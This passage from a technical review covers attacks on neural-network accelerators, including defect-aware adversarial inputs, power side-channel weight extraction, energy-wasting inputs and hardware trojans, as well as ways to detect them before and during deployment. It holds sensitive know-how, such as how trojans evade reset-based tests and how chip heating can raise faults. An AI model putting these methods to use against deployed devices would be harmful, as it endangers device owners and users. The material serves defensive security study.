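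Research on this combination has focused on resistive memory, an experimental technology that stores weights and multiplies by them in the same place. Each cell has an adjustable conductance G. Applying a voltage V produces a current V × G, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, which gives a neuron's weighted sum. This saves the energy of moving weights from a separate memory. But some cells get stuck at their highest or lowest conductance, and others drift from their programmed values.

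In *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who measures these defects and builds an accurate model of one chip. The attacker starts with an ordinary adversarial image, compares the gradients of the defective network with those of a defect-free one, and changes up to ten more pixels where the gradients differ most.

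Adversarial training had already made the networks resistant to projected gradient descent, but the new attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. A control attack that changed extra pixels by the same procedure, but used only the defect-free network's gradient, did only slightly better than projected gradient descent, so most of the gain came from knowing the defects. The attack is also specific to the chip, because the defect-free network's feature maps for the attacked images looked much like those for clean images.

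Lv and colleagues also report that the defects alone lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary adversarial images from 49.7% to 30.9%. However, its accuracy on clean images rose from 85.1% to 91.1%. Defects would not normally improve accuracy, so the extra training used to make the network tolerate them probably changed it in other ways. Some of the lost robustness may therefore reflect the usual trade-off in adversarial training between robustness and clean accuracy. On MNIST, the defects lowered accuracy on adversarial images by only 1.2 percentage points.

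*Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* (Shang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) uses a more realistic circuit in which two cells store each weight. The weight is the difference between their conductances, so a weight of 0.6 on a scale up to 1 could be stored as 0.6 in the positive cell and almost 0 in the negative one. If the positive cell sticks at its lowest value, the weight becomes 0. If the negative cell sticks at its highest, the weight becomes −0.4, but if it sticks at its lowest, the weight doesn't change. Two of the eight possible cases are harmless, so counting stuck cells overstates the damage.

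They simulated attacks on a digit classifier that had also been adversarially trained. The table shows its accuracy under the earlier attack and under an enhanced one that tries several combinations of pixel changes.

| Kind of defect | Earlier attack | Enhanced attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck weights, one cell per weight | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Stuck cells, two per weight | 64.1% | 48.2% |
| Small variations in conductance | 46.4% | 38.0% |
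| Weights reduced to 3 bits | 67.2% | 56.2% |

Small variations were more useful to the attacker than stuck cells, and they are harder for an owner to find and replace. The paper reports 49.4% accuracy under the variation-based attack, compared with 60.5% for stuck weights, so the attack improved by 11.1 percentage points. The paper's conclusion instead describes the 49.4% figure as the improvement in attack success.

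Shang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could heat the chip to increase faults, without needing a laser or waiting for defects to occur naturally. In their simulations, faults in the first two layers did nearly as much damage as faults throughout the network, although those layers held less than 1% of the weights. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes NeuroHammer, a version of Rowhammer in which heat from one memory cell disturbs its neighbours. The paper's evidence for this attack also comes from simulation, not from measurements on a physical memory array.

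*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), however, reports that an image classifier became harder to fool when it ran on a real chip with phase-change memory, a related technology. Some of the extra robustness remained even when the attacker had full access to the hardware. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which such access removed much of the benefit.

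These findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of imperfection. A stuck cell has the same effect on every inference, so an attacker can measure it once and account for it. Random noise changes each time and makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. A real chip has both, and the simulated attacks assume that the attacker can map the fixed imperfections accurately. The owner can map them too, and Lv and colleagues found that adversarial training that included the chip's own variations protected against their attack.

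### Copying a model through its power use

A running chip leaks information that could help an attacker build a surrogate model for preparing adversarial inputs. A circuit uses more power when more of its bits change, so a trace (a recording of power use or radio emissions during inference) partly reflects the calculation.

The network's structure is usually easier to recover than its weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack evaluated on a commercial Xilinx accelerator for FPGAs. Convolution layers produce repeating patterns with characteristic peaks, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, produces sharp spikes. Counting the repetitions can reveal the number of layers, and the length of each section gives clues to the size of that layer. Counting is harder on chips that do much of the work in parallel.

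To recover weights, an attacker uses a statistical method called correlation power analysis. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how many bits of an intermediate result would be 1 for each of many known inputs, and compares these predictions with the measured power consumption. The correct guess should match best.

Suppose the attacker wants the first "stop" weight, which is 2, and tries inputs of 3, 5 and 7. The products are 6, 10 and 14, which have 2, 2 and 3 bits set to 1. If the weight were 3, the counts would be 2, 4 and 3, so the attacker can reject that guess. A weight of 1 would give 2, 2 and 3, the same counts as the correct weight, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. The attacker therefore needs later results, such as the total after the second product, to distinguish 1 from 2.

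Researchers have extracted weights from several kinds of edge hardware, usually with restrictions. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites power attacks that recovered networks from several microcontrollers. It also describes an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights from the first two layers, but only for filters with one input and one output channel. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the ReLU function complicates extraction and that mistakes in one layer spread to the next.

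Two attacks published in 2025 concern more powerful edge devices. BarraCUDA, cited in *Kraken* (2026), targeted weights on edge GPUs. TPUXtract, cited in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), extracts a network's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size and type of each layer.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who sees the expected leakage without noise, to test the limits of weight extraction. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a complete key for AES, a standard encryption method, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network.

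One obstacle is floating-point rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If a running total is 8 and the next input is 0.01, any positive weight below about 0.39 adds less than half a step, so the total stays at 8 and all those weights look identical to the attacker. An 8-bit integer model with a 32-bit accumulator avoids this problem. Another obstacle is that activations vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker fewer differences to compare. Using realistic images instead of random ones partly makes up for this.

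An attacker often needs only an approximate copy of the model that classifies about as well as the original. The table shows how many noise-free traces it took to make such a copy.

| Target | Layers | Traces for an approximate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Even a little noise could multiply the number of traces needed to extract the weights by 100. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Collecting that many would take almost four days at 30 images a second and one trace per image. An attacker who can feed images to the device and read its outputs can instead build a surrogate with only about half an hour of images at the same speed, so weight extraction may not be worth the effort.

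Extraction could matter more when the device does not reveal its outputs, or when the attacker needs only the model's structure. An attacker who knows the number and type of layers can train a surrogate with the same architecture. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that extraction can make adversarial attacks more effective, but their survey does not measure the gain. Lee and colleagues cite a remote attack that used a processor's own power-monitoring software instead of a probe.

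Existing transfer tests give a rough idea of how much an exact copy of the target model might help an attacker. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-18 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often when prepared on its full-precision version than on a different network. The gain could be larger where attacks prepared on other surrogates transfer badly, as the published patch attacks did on commercial cars.

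### Inputs that waste time or energy

Some hardware saves energy by doing less work for easy inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs, called sponge examples, that remove the saving. The model may still give the right answer, so neither clean accuracy nor the usual attack success rate would reveal the attack.

Many activations in a neural network are zero, and an accelerator can skip multiplications by zero because they add nothing to the total. If 60% of the activations are zero for ordinary images, the chip performs 40% of the possible multiplications. An input that lowered the share of zeros to 20% would double that number. An attacker can find such an input by following the gradient, as for any other adversarial input, but to increase the total activation instead of the loss.

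The worst possible input would leave no zeros, and the chip would do 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times its normal number of multiplications. If multiplication accounted for half of the device's energy use, the total would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 times normal. A battery meant to last 12 months would last about 7 if the attack affected every inference. An attacker who could reach the camera for only an hour a day would shorten battery life much less.

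An early exit saves work by having the network make a preliminary prediction partway through and stop if one class has a clear lead. Suppose the small classifier is the preliminary stage of a larger network, and the device exits there when one class leads by at least 4. The original input gives "stop" a lead of 6, so the device exits early. Changing each value by 0.5 in the adversarial direction cuts the lead to 3, so the device has to run the rest of the network, even though the preliminary answer is still "stop".

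If the preliminary stage takes 20% of the full network's work and 80% of images exit there, the average image takes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36% of the work of a full run. An attack that forces every image through the whole network would multiply the average work by 2.8. The delay can matter more than the energy. If a full run takes 100 milliseconds and an early exit takes 20, the attack adds 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels just over a metre.

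These percentages and times are assumptions, and a given device could lose much more or almost nothing. An accelerator that multiplies by every activation, including zeros, takes the same time for every image. Lee and colleagues note that accelerators can apply ReLU in a fixed number of clock cycles, whereas on some microcontrollers its timing depends on the values being processed. The designer can calculate the worst case by assuming that no activation is zero and no image exits early. A device whose battery and deadlines allow for that case will keep working under attack, although it loses some of the benefit of the shortcuts.

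An attacker who controls the circuit can waste energy without special inputs. Lee and colleagues also list hardware trojans that drain the battery until the device is unavailable.

### Which combinations need both parts

A simple way to classify these attacks is to remove one part and see what the attacker can still do.

| Combination | Without the hardware part | Without the input or model part |
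|---|---|---|
| LATCH | The model gives normal answers | A one-byte fault has no noticeable effect |
| Defects and a small perturbation | A larger perturbation may still work | Ordinary images usually get the right answer |
| Side channel and surrogate | The attacker can build a surrogate from queries | The attacker has a copy but has changed no answers |
| Inputs that waste energy | The cost stays the same if the chip takes no shortcuts | The device uses its normal time and energy |

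Of the attacks in this section, only LATCH resembles HAMLOCK in needing to compromise both the model and the hardware. HAMLOCK alters the model and the chip, while LATCH combines a compromised model with a hardware fault. A defender can therefore stop LATCH by securing either the model or the hardware. LATCH isn't an input attack in the strict sense, because it works with any image.

Hardware defects and side channels make an adversarial input easier to find or reduce the perturbation it needs. An attacker could still train a surrogate on the outputs of a chip that leaks nothing, and a model on a chip with no defective memory cells would still be exposed to ordinary adversarial inputs. Energy attacks depend on the hardware, but the attacker changes only the input and exploits shortcuts that the designer added on purpose.

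## Finding a trojan before the device is used

Engineers can look for a trojan at several stages before a device goes into use. They can read the circuit description, prove that the circuit computes the right function, test the finished chip, measure its power and timing, or photograph its layers. Early checks give the clearest view of the circuit, but they can't find a trojan that someone adds later, for example at the foundry.

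### Reading the circuit description

A reviewer can read the register-transfer code and look for logic that serves no specified purpose. A large accelerator has too much code to check by reading alone, so tools narrow the search. *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators* (Sun, Halak and Kazmierski) describes unused circuit identification, which flags circuitry that none of the design's verification tests activates. An attacker can respond by keeping most of the trojan active during tests. FINN-Tro's counter advances with every inference, so even a short test activates it. Only the payload stays idle.

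Information-flow analysis traces which signals can influence which others, however rarely they do so. An analysis tool attaches a label to a signal and follows it through every gate the signal can affect. Engineers set a rule, for example that the logits may depend only on the current image, the weights and the accelerator's settings. A label on FINN-Tro's counter would reach the logits and break this rule. The trojan that replaces the next image after an unusual activation would also break it, because it lets one image affect the logits for another.

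HAMLOCK would pass this test, because its trigger comes from the current image, which is allowed to influence the logits. A stricter rule could require every activation to reach the logits only through the layers that follow it, but the engineers would have to think of that rule in advance. Warnecke and colleagues add that the analysis requires some knowledge of a core's internals, which a buyer of an encrypted core doesn't have.

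A dishonest supplier can also change the specification so that the altered circuit matches it. Sun and colleagues therefore advise designers to use only trustworthy suppliers and to avoid open-source designs unless someone has checked them thoroughly. Warnecke and colleagues suggest open-source designs as a possible remedy because outsiders can verify them. The two recommendations are compatible, since open code helps only if someone competent examines it.

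### Machine learning and language models as reviewers

Some detectors treat a circuit as a graph, with its parts as points and its connections as lines, and use a neural network trained to recognise trojans in such graphs. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) reports that its best model found 92.30% of the trojans, that 98.66% of its alarms were correct, and that it was 92.4% accurate overall. If all three figures come from the same test set, about 85% of the test cases contained a trojan, and the model wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones.

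In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier techniques for raising too many false alarms. On standard benchmark circuits, their own method correctly identified more than 98% of both infected and clean cases. Even a 2% false-alarm rate is a burden when trojans are rare. A company that used such a tool on 1,000 IP cores, one of them infected, would have to investigate about 20 clean cores along with the infected one.

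Language models can support such checks. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey how these models are used to list what a chip must protect, describe threats, and write tests and formal rules. They also ran an automated workflow on the part of NVDLA that receives configuration commands from the host processor. The workflow found that this module accepts every request and that the 50-bit request format has no field for the sender's privileges.

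The workflow then wrote tests for a simulation. Of 31 requests, 30 reached the accelerator's internal units, and the workflow flagged each as a security violation. The module also accepted the other request, which went to an unused address. All 30 violations have the same cause, a missing access check in a published design with no known trojan, so 30 out of 31 is not a trojan detection rate. The study also did not test a comparison module with a working check, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

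Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, since the rest of a chip may block untrusted requests before they reach it. They also warn that language models can produce false findings, so engineers have to check the results by simulation or formal proof. The case study is evidence that such a workflow can find an ordinary weakness in an accelerator, but a trojan's designer would try to hide the weakness they inserted.

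### Proving that the circuit matches the model

An equivalence check determines whether any input makes two designs give different outputs. A program called a solver searches for such an input by reasoning about the logic that connects inputs to outputs, so it doesn't have to try every input one by one. If it proves that no such input exists, the designs agree on every input.

Quantised models suit this method because integer arithmetic gives exactly one correct output for each input. The reference must follow the same rounding and clamping rules as the circuit, or the solver will report harmless differences.

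A solver that starts from a reset circuit and follows it through 100 inferences will miss a trojan whose counter activates it on the 101st. Engineers can instead let the solver choose any starting values for the circuit's registers. The solver can then set the counter to one below its limit and find the mismatch after a single inference. However, it may also choose combinations of values that never occur in use, and engineers have to rule out the resulting false alarms.

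The main drawback of formal verification is the amount of computation it needs. Multipliers are hard for solvers to handle, and a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so engineers would have to check an accelerator block by block. An accelerator that can run any model is even harder to verify, because the proof has to hold for every possible set of weights.

Warnecke and colleagues reject formal verification in their scenario because the malicious party would have to carry it out. That objection holds if only the supplier can read the code, but the buyer could do the verification after obtaining the code, as could an independent laboratory if the supplier gave it the code. Even then, a proof about outputs doesn't cover a trojan that leaks data or drains the battery, or one that the foundry adds afterwards.

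### Closing the gap in the toolchain

FINN-Tro escapes FINN's built-in check because that check uses one input and resets the circuit each time. Running many images in sequence without a reset would catch a counter with a low limit. The MNIST accelerator that Ahmed and colleagues tested processes 737,655 images a second, so it would exhaust a 32-bit counter in 97 minutes, but a 48-bit counter would take 12 years. The CIFAR-10 accelerator is much slower and would not exhaust even a 28-bit counter in a day. Each extra bit adds very little circuitry and doubles the length of the test.

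Testers should therefore combine longer tests with an equivalence check between the quantised model and the generated circuit. The checking software must come from a different source than the suspect compiler, or the same attacker could tamper with both. Ahmed and colleagues note that third-party tools for generating accelerators typically lack robust equivalence checks. They have not yet evaluated such checks against FINN-Tro but plan to.

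An easier precaution is to generate the accelerator with two separately obtained copies of the compiler and compare the results. FINN-Tro adds visible code to the C++ description of the last layer, so a clean copy of the same version would produce a different file. The comparison will not reveal the trojan if both copies come from the same compromised release.

### Testing the finished chip

Random tests rarely set off a well-designed trigger, but testers can improve their chances without knowing what the trigger is. In the earlier example, four wires each carry a 1 in 1% of random tests, and all four do so together once in 100 million tests. If engineers choose inputs that make each wire carry a 1 in 10% of tests, all four will do so together once in 10,000 tests. To choose those inputs, they need a gate-level description of the circuit, which a buyer may not have.

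Accelerators are easier to check than many other chips because anyone with the quantised model can calculate the correct output in software and compare it with the chip's. This comparison is much more sensitive than measuring accuracy, because a single unexplained mismatch is evidence of a fault or a trojan. If a trojan changes the output for a share f of images, the chance of missing it in N independent images is (1 − f)ᴺ. For f = 2.5%, the highest rate measured for FeSHI's least active trigger, testing 118 images gives a 95% chance of detecting the trojan.

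Comparing logits can reveal more than comparing final answers. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan replaces 30 weights whenever the target model runs, with or without the trigger pattern. The model still classifies most ordinary images correctly, but some of their logits should change slightly. Warnecke and colleagues agree that comparing many outputs with those of a software version would expose discrepancies, but would not identify the trigger.

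Their attacker, however, loads the false weights after the sale, so a factory test would find nothing wrong. HAMLOCK's trojan is also hard to find, because it does not change the logits until the pattern appears. Lee and colleagues conclude that functional testing mainly finds trojans with common triggers and obvious effects, and recommend combining it with measurements of the chip's physical behaviour.

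### Measuring power and timing

A trojan's extra gates draw current even when it is dormant, and connecting them to an existing wire slows the signals on that wire. Testers can measure both effects and compare the results with those from a golden reference, a chip known to be unaltered. Designers can also build in ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch back and forth continuously. Extra circuitry nearby can change how fast they switch.

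*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit of these methods at trojans 0.1% to 0.01% the size of the original circuit. Detecting trojans that small is difficult because even chips without a trojan differ from one another.

Suppose an accelerator uses 1,000 milliwatts and clean chips typically differ by 30 milliwatts. A trojan that makes up 0.24% of the circuit and draws a proportional share of power adds 2.4 milliwatts, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation. But if a probe measures only the 1% of the chip that contains the trojan, the normal reading is 10 milliwatts and the typical variation is 0.3 milliwatts, so the extra 2.4 milliwatts is easy to see. A dormant trojan would draw less, and the tester would have to scan the whole chip to find it.

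Lee and colleagues cite work that combines such high-resolution sensing with deep learning and needs no golden reference. Ghimire, Amsaad and colleagues (2023), also working without a golden reference, put trojans of various sizes on an FPGA and used an algorithm to group the measurements by similarity. They achieved 93% accuracy.

In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe tested an FPGA circuit that performs AES encryption. They trained a neural network to compress and rebuild power traces from the clean circuit, then flagged any trace that it rebuilt badly. The method was 84.3% accurate on 20,000 clean and 20,000 infected traces. It needed no examples of trojans, but the tester must have a trusted circuit to supply the clean traces. The trojan was a ring oscillator, which switches constantly once active and is probably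 easier to detect than a dormant trigger.

No published study appears to report how often power analysis detects trojans in neural-network accelerators. Studies usually report how much circuitry and power the trojans add instead. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, for example, describes six trojans that gradually reduce the accuracy of a digit-recognition accelerator on an FPGA. They increased the number of look-up tables by at most 0.30% and power by less than 25 milliwatts. Those figures suggest that detection would be hard, but a fair test would measure infected and clean accelerators on many boards and count how often power analysis misclassifies them.

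### Photographing the chip

A designer can compare the finished chip with the layout sent to the foundry. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time by polishing or etching and photograph each with an electron microscope. The images can show a trojan whether or not it activates, which is why *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes imaging as the most exhaustive check. The same paper estimates that recording a whole chip with a conventional laser-scanning microscope would take several hours to tens of days.

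Removing the layers destroys the chip, so a company can inspect only a sample. Inspecting one chip is enough if the foundry has altered all of them. If it has altered only 1%, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including an altered chip.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the method on chips from four manufacturing generations, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for trojans, and the other tried to find them by comparing the layouts with the microscope images. The results were encouraging overall, but the second team missed some changes on the smallest chips, according to the Horst Görtz Institute's *detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expect specialised microscopes, cleanroom conditions and machine learning to improve detection.

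*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) used the same images to look for a different weakness. Designers build chips from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for common gates. Some cells with different functions look alike in the images, and a foundry could swap one for another without adding anything. Sharper images or methods that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might expose the swap. The paper did not test whether electrical measurements would expose it.

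Imaging also depends on having a trojan-free layout to compare the chip against. If an IP core supplier put the trojan in the design, the layout will contain it too, and the chip will match. A buyer without the layout would have to reconstruct the circuit from the images and then work out which parts don't belong. On an FPGA, the trojan is in the configuration file, so a photograph of the chip would not show it.

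### What each method can find

| Method | Trojan from an IP core supplier | Trojan from the toolchain | Trojan from the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and information flow | Possible if the buyer can read the code | Possible if reviewers examine the generated circuit | Missed |
| Equivalence proof | Possible with readable code and a trusted reference | Possible with an independent checker | Missed |
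| Logic testing | Mainly common triggers | Mainly common triggers | Mainly common triggers |
| Power and timing | Usually missed, because every chip has the trojan | Possible if a clean build exists | Possible if the trojan is large enough |
| Imaging | Possible only by analysing an unfamiliar circuit | Missed if the layout already contains the trojan | Possible, except for some look-alike cells |

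Sun and colleagues argue that trojans added during chip integration or fabrication are easier to detect because the attacker can make only limited changes. They expect typical verification and sign-off tools to catch these trojans. But engineers use sign-off tools before they send the design to the foundry, so those tools can catch an integrator's changes but not the foundry's.

### Are trojans in accelerators practically undetectable?

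Warnecke and colleagues describe their trojan as hardly possible to detect, and Amgain and colleagues call HAMLOCK undetectable. Such claims rest on three premises: no golden reference exists, there are too many possible inputs to test, and the trojan's overhead cannot be distinguished from normal differences between chips.

The lack of a golden reference is a serious problem for the buyer of a closed IP core. Every copy of the core contains the same trojan, so comparing one chip with another doesn't reveal it. A designer who distrusts only the foundry, however, can compare the chip with a clean layout. Both the buyer and the designer may also have the quantised model, which is a golden reference for the chip's outputs even when no golden chip exists.

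A real accelerator has too many possible inputs to test them all. But some published trojans activate on several images in every hundred, and a short test comparing the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model in software would catch them. A proof can cover all inputs if an independent reviewer can read the circuit description. The hardest case to detect before use is a trojan like HAMLOCK in a chip that the buyer can test only from outside.

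Overhead is the weakest of the three premises. HAMLOCK adds up to 0.10% to an accelerator's area, and Warnecke and colleagues' trojan adds 0.24%, so both can fall within the range of sizes that power and timing methods have detected on other circuits. Hu and colleagues' memory trojan takes up 0.00065% of a large data-centre chip, far below that range. A whole-chip power reading would probably miss all three, but nobody has shown that careful local measurements would miss the larger two.

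The buyer of a closed core may be unable in practice to detect a trojan with a rare trigger. A designer who distrusts only the foundry can find many trojans by imaging the chip, if the product justifies the expense. Users of an open compiler such as FINN are in the best position because they have access to both the model and the generated code, but they mainly lack a suitable checking tool.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

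The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most connected products with software or electronics, but cars and medical devices mostly come under separate rules. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027. The maker of a doorbell camera, for example, will have to assess the product's security risks, protect its programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period.

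The Act can apply to tampering inside a chip because it covers hardware as well as software, including components sold separately. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use components from other companies, but the Act doesn't prescribe imaging, equivalence proofs or any other test for altered circuits. It requires a bill of materials for software, which would not reveal extra gates in an accelerator.

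A manufacturer that learned attackers were using a trojan in its products would probably have to report it, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. How thoroughly the manufacturer must check for trojans beforehand depends on its own risk assessment and on what regulators accept as due diligence.

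## Detecting attacks while the device runs

Tests before deployment can miss a trojan with a rare trigger, and they can't find a fault that nobody has injected yet. A defence that runs during inference can respond to both, but only if the attack changes something the defence monitors. For example, a check on the stored weights can't detect an altered camera image.

### Protecting the weights in memory

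Encrypting external memory keeps an attacker from reading the weights off the circuit board, but it doesn't prevent changes. In one common form of encryption, the chip combines the data with a secret stream of bits, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. The chip therefore also needs authentication, in which it uses a secret key to calculate a short tag for each block of memory and recalculates the tag whenever it reads the block. Someone without the key can't produce a matching tag for altered data. The tag also has to cover the block's address and the model's version, or an attacker could put back an old block with its valid tag. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block takes 12.5% more memory.

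A microcontroller that keeps its weights in flash can instead check the whole model at intervals. A simple sum of the weights detects most accidental errors. In the small classifier, the "go" weights (1, 2, 1, −1) add up to 3. An attacker could change them to (5, −2, 1, −1), which also add up to 3 but raise the "go" score from 12 to 20, above the 18 for "stop". A cryptographic hash would detect this change, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same hash.

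The device also has to repeat the check, because a fault like those in the Intel stick experiments can occur after start-up. If a camera makes ten decisions a second and checks its weights once a minute, it can make up to 600 decisions with damaged weights before the next check detects the damage.

Neither method covers what happens to the weights inside the accelerator. If a trojan adds 7 to the finished "go" score, the device answers "go" even though all eight stored weights are intact and their hash is correct. FINN-Tro, built by Ahmed and colleagues, would escape a weight check in the same way. The programmable trojan of Warnecke and colleagues would too, unless the check read the accelerator's internal buffer using a circuit the attacker didn't control.

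### Computing the answer twice

Running the same image through the same circuit twice and comparing the results can expose a brief fault, because the attacker would have to cause the same error both times to avoid detection. This check misses a flipped bit in a stored weight, because both runs read the same corrupted value.

Comparing a chip's outputs with those of a second chip can reveal damage to the first, but two chips with the same trojan would both add 7 to the "go" score and give the same wrong answer. Their answers might differ if the trigger were a counter and one chip had processed more images, but a printed pattern would trigger both trojans at once.

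The second calculation should therefore come from a different source. Many edge devices have a general-purpose processor beside the accelerator, and it could recompute an occasional image in software. With an integer model, the two sets of logits should match exactly. If the processor checked one image in 1,000, chosen at random, it would catch a trojan that corrupts the result for every fifth image after about 5,000 images on average, or just over eight minutes at ten images a second. But it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a trojan that activates on a single image. Checking every image would close this gap, but the processor would then have to repeat all of the accelerator's work, which would remove most of the benefit of having an accelerator.

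None of these comparisons detects an adversarial input, because a sound circuit gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The Southampton redundancy schemes

To reduce overhead, Sun and colleagues at the University of Southampton added redundancy only to the parts of an accelerator where a trojan did the most damage. They designed accelerators for three small networks that classify traffic signs, then altered one processing element at a time. A trojan in the unit that picks the highest score made it pick the lowest, so the device misclassified every image. Trojans in the activation units caused errors on 68% to 91% of images, and those in the pooling units that handle the centre of the picture caused errors on 16% to 35%.

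The first scheme, selective hardware redundancy, builds three copies of each vulnerable element and takes a majority vote. The second, selective hardware and time redundancy, adds two checking elements that repeat the work of the others in turn. If the results differ, a backup replaces the faulty element.

| | Hardware redundancy | Hardware and time redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra circuit area | 6–10% | 0.2–0.4% |
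| Response time | Immediate | Up to 52–148 clock cycles, depending on the network |
| Images misclassified under attack | 9–14% | 5–14% |

Without a trojan, the accelerators misclassified 4% to 9% of images. Applying the majority vote to every element would have increased the area by about 99%. The second scheme adds little area because it needs only 128 extra logic modules in every design.

At 100 MHz, the 148-cycle delay lasts about 1.5 microseconds, which hardly matters if the trojan stays active. A brief payload is harder to catch. The largest design checks one of its 144 activation elements per cycle, so an error that affects one element for a single cycle has less than a 1% chance of occurring when that element is checked.

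Sun and colleagues got their results from simulation and their area figures from FPGA synthesis, and they assumed that the attacker alters only one element. If the attacker alters an element and one of its copies, the vote can fail. They suggest adding more copies, but a supplier who alters the shared design of an element alters every copy. Their threat model excludes dishonest IP suppliers.

The choice of what to protect also depends on which trojans were tested. The trojans in the convolution and fully connected layers did little harm, but they only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode. FINN-Tro makes much larger changes in the block that computes the logits, and neither scheme protects that block.

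### AdvScan: detecting adversarial inputs from power use

An adversarial input can make a network output "6" with slightly different activations from those a real 6 produces, so the chip's power use may differ too. Paul and Zuzak built AdvScan to detect attacks from such differences in power use. It needs no access to the weights or activations, so a manufacturer could use it with a licensed model supplied as closed software.

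In tests of AdvScan, power traces were recorded as the voltage across a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's power supply line while the chip computed the model's last layer. Before deployment, AdvScan collects about 100 traces from normal inputs for each class. It keeps only a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 MHz, picks one trace per class as a template and measures how closely the others correlate with it. During use, it correlates each new trace with the template for the class the model predicted. A one-sample t-test then compares the result with the normal correlations, and AdvScan raises an alarm if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵.

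Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE. The models recognised handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands, and the attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner. Across 318,400 normal and adversarial inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks, 26 on the first board and 14 on the second, and raised no false alarms. Running the analysis on the microcontroller increased the time per answer from 0.96 to about 2.6 milliseconds. A device can hold back its answer until the check is complete, or act immediately and risk the alarm coming after it has acted.

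The AdvScan paper also tests an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and weakens the perturbation until the alarm stops. In 500 trials per attack, the model was giving the right answer again by the time the alarm stopped. However, this attacker changes only the strength of the perturbation and doesn't try to shape the chip's power use. A stronger attacker would search for an input that gives the wrong answer and also makes the last layer's activations resemble those of a genuine image of the wrong class. Under the threat model, the attacker has full access to the model, which is enough to run that search. AdvScan hasn't been tested against this attack, so its detection rate applies only to attackers who ignore power use.

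The statistical test as printed also uses the wrong margin for a single trace. It divides the difference between the new correlation and the normal average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n normal correlations. That margin is right for an average of n traces, but a single trace varies much more. With n = 100, an ordinary trace one standard deviation from the average would score t = 10, while a score of about 4.7 is enough to raise the alarm. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, about 64% of normal inputs would set it off. The experiments produced no false alarms, which suggests that they used a different calculation, and anyone rebuilding the detector would need to know what it was.

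Each template is specific to one model on one type of hardware, so the manufacturer has to record new ones after a substantial model update. Ageing can also change a chip's power use and cause false alarms until someone recalibrates the detector.

### How many false alarms can "none" allow?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent normal inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

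(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A camera that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so even a very low rate can produce many alarms.

| Normal inputs tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible rate | False alarms per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,592 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 259 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26 |
| 318,400 | 0.00094% | 8 |

The last row is more favourable to AdvScan than its results justify, because some of the 318,400 inputs were adversarial. Paul and Zuzak do not state how many were normal. If 10,000 were, their result would be compatible with 259 false alarms a day, though the true rate could be far lower.

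Alarms are harder to act on because attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker shows the camera ten adversarial images in a day and the detector catches them all. With 259 false alarms on the same day, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. To show that the detector raises at most one false alarm a day, a tester would need about 2.6 million normal inputs without an alarm, or three full days of the camera's decisions. In practice, the test would take longer because consecutive video frames look alike and aren't independent tests.

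### Monitors that researchers have built or simulated

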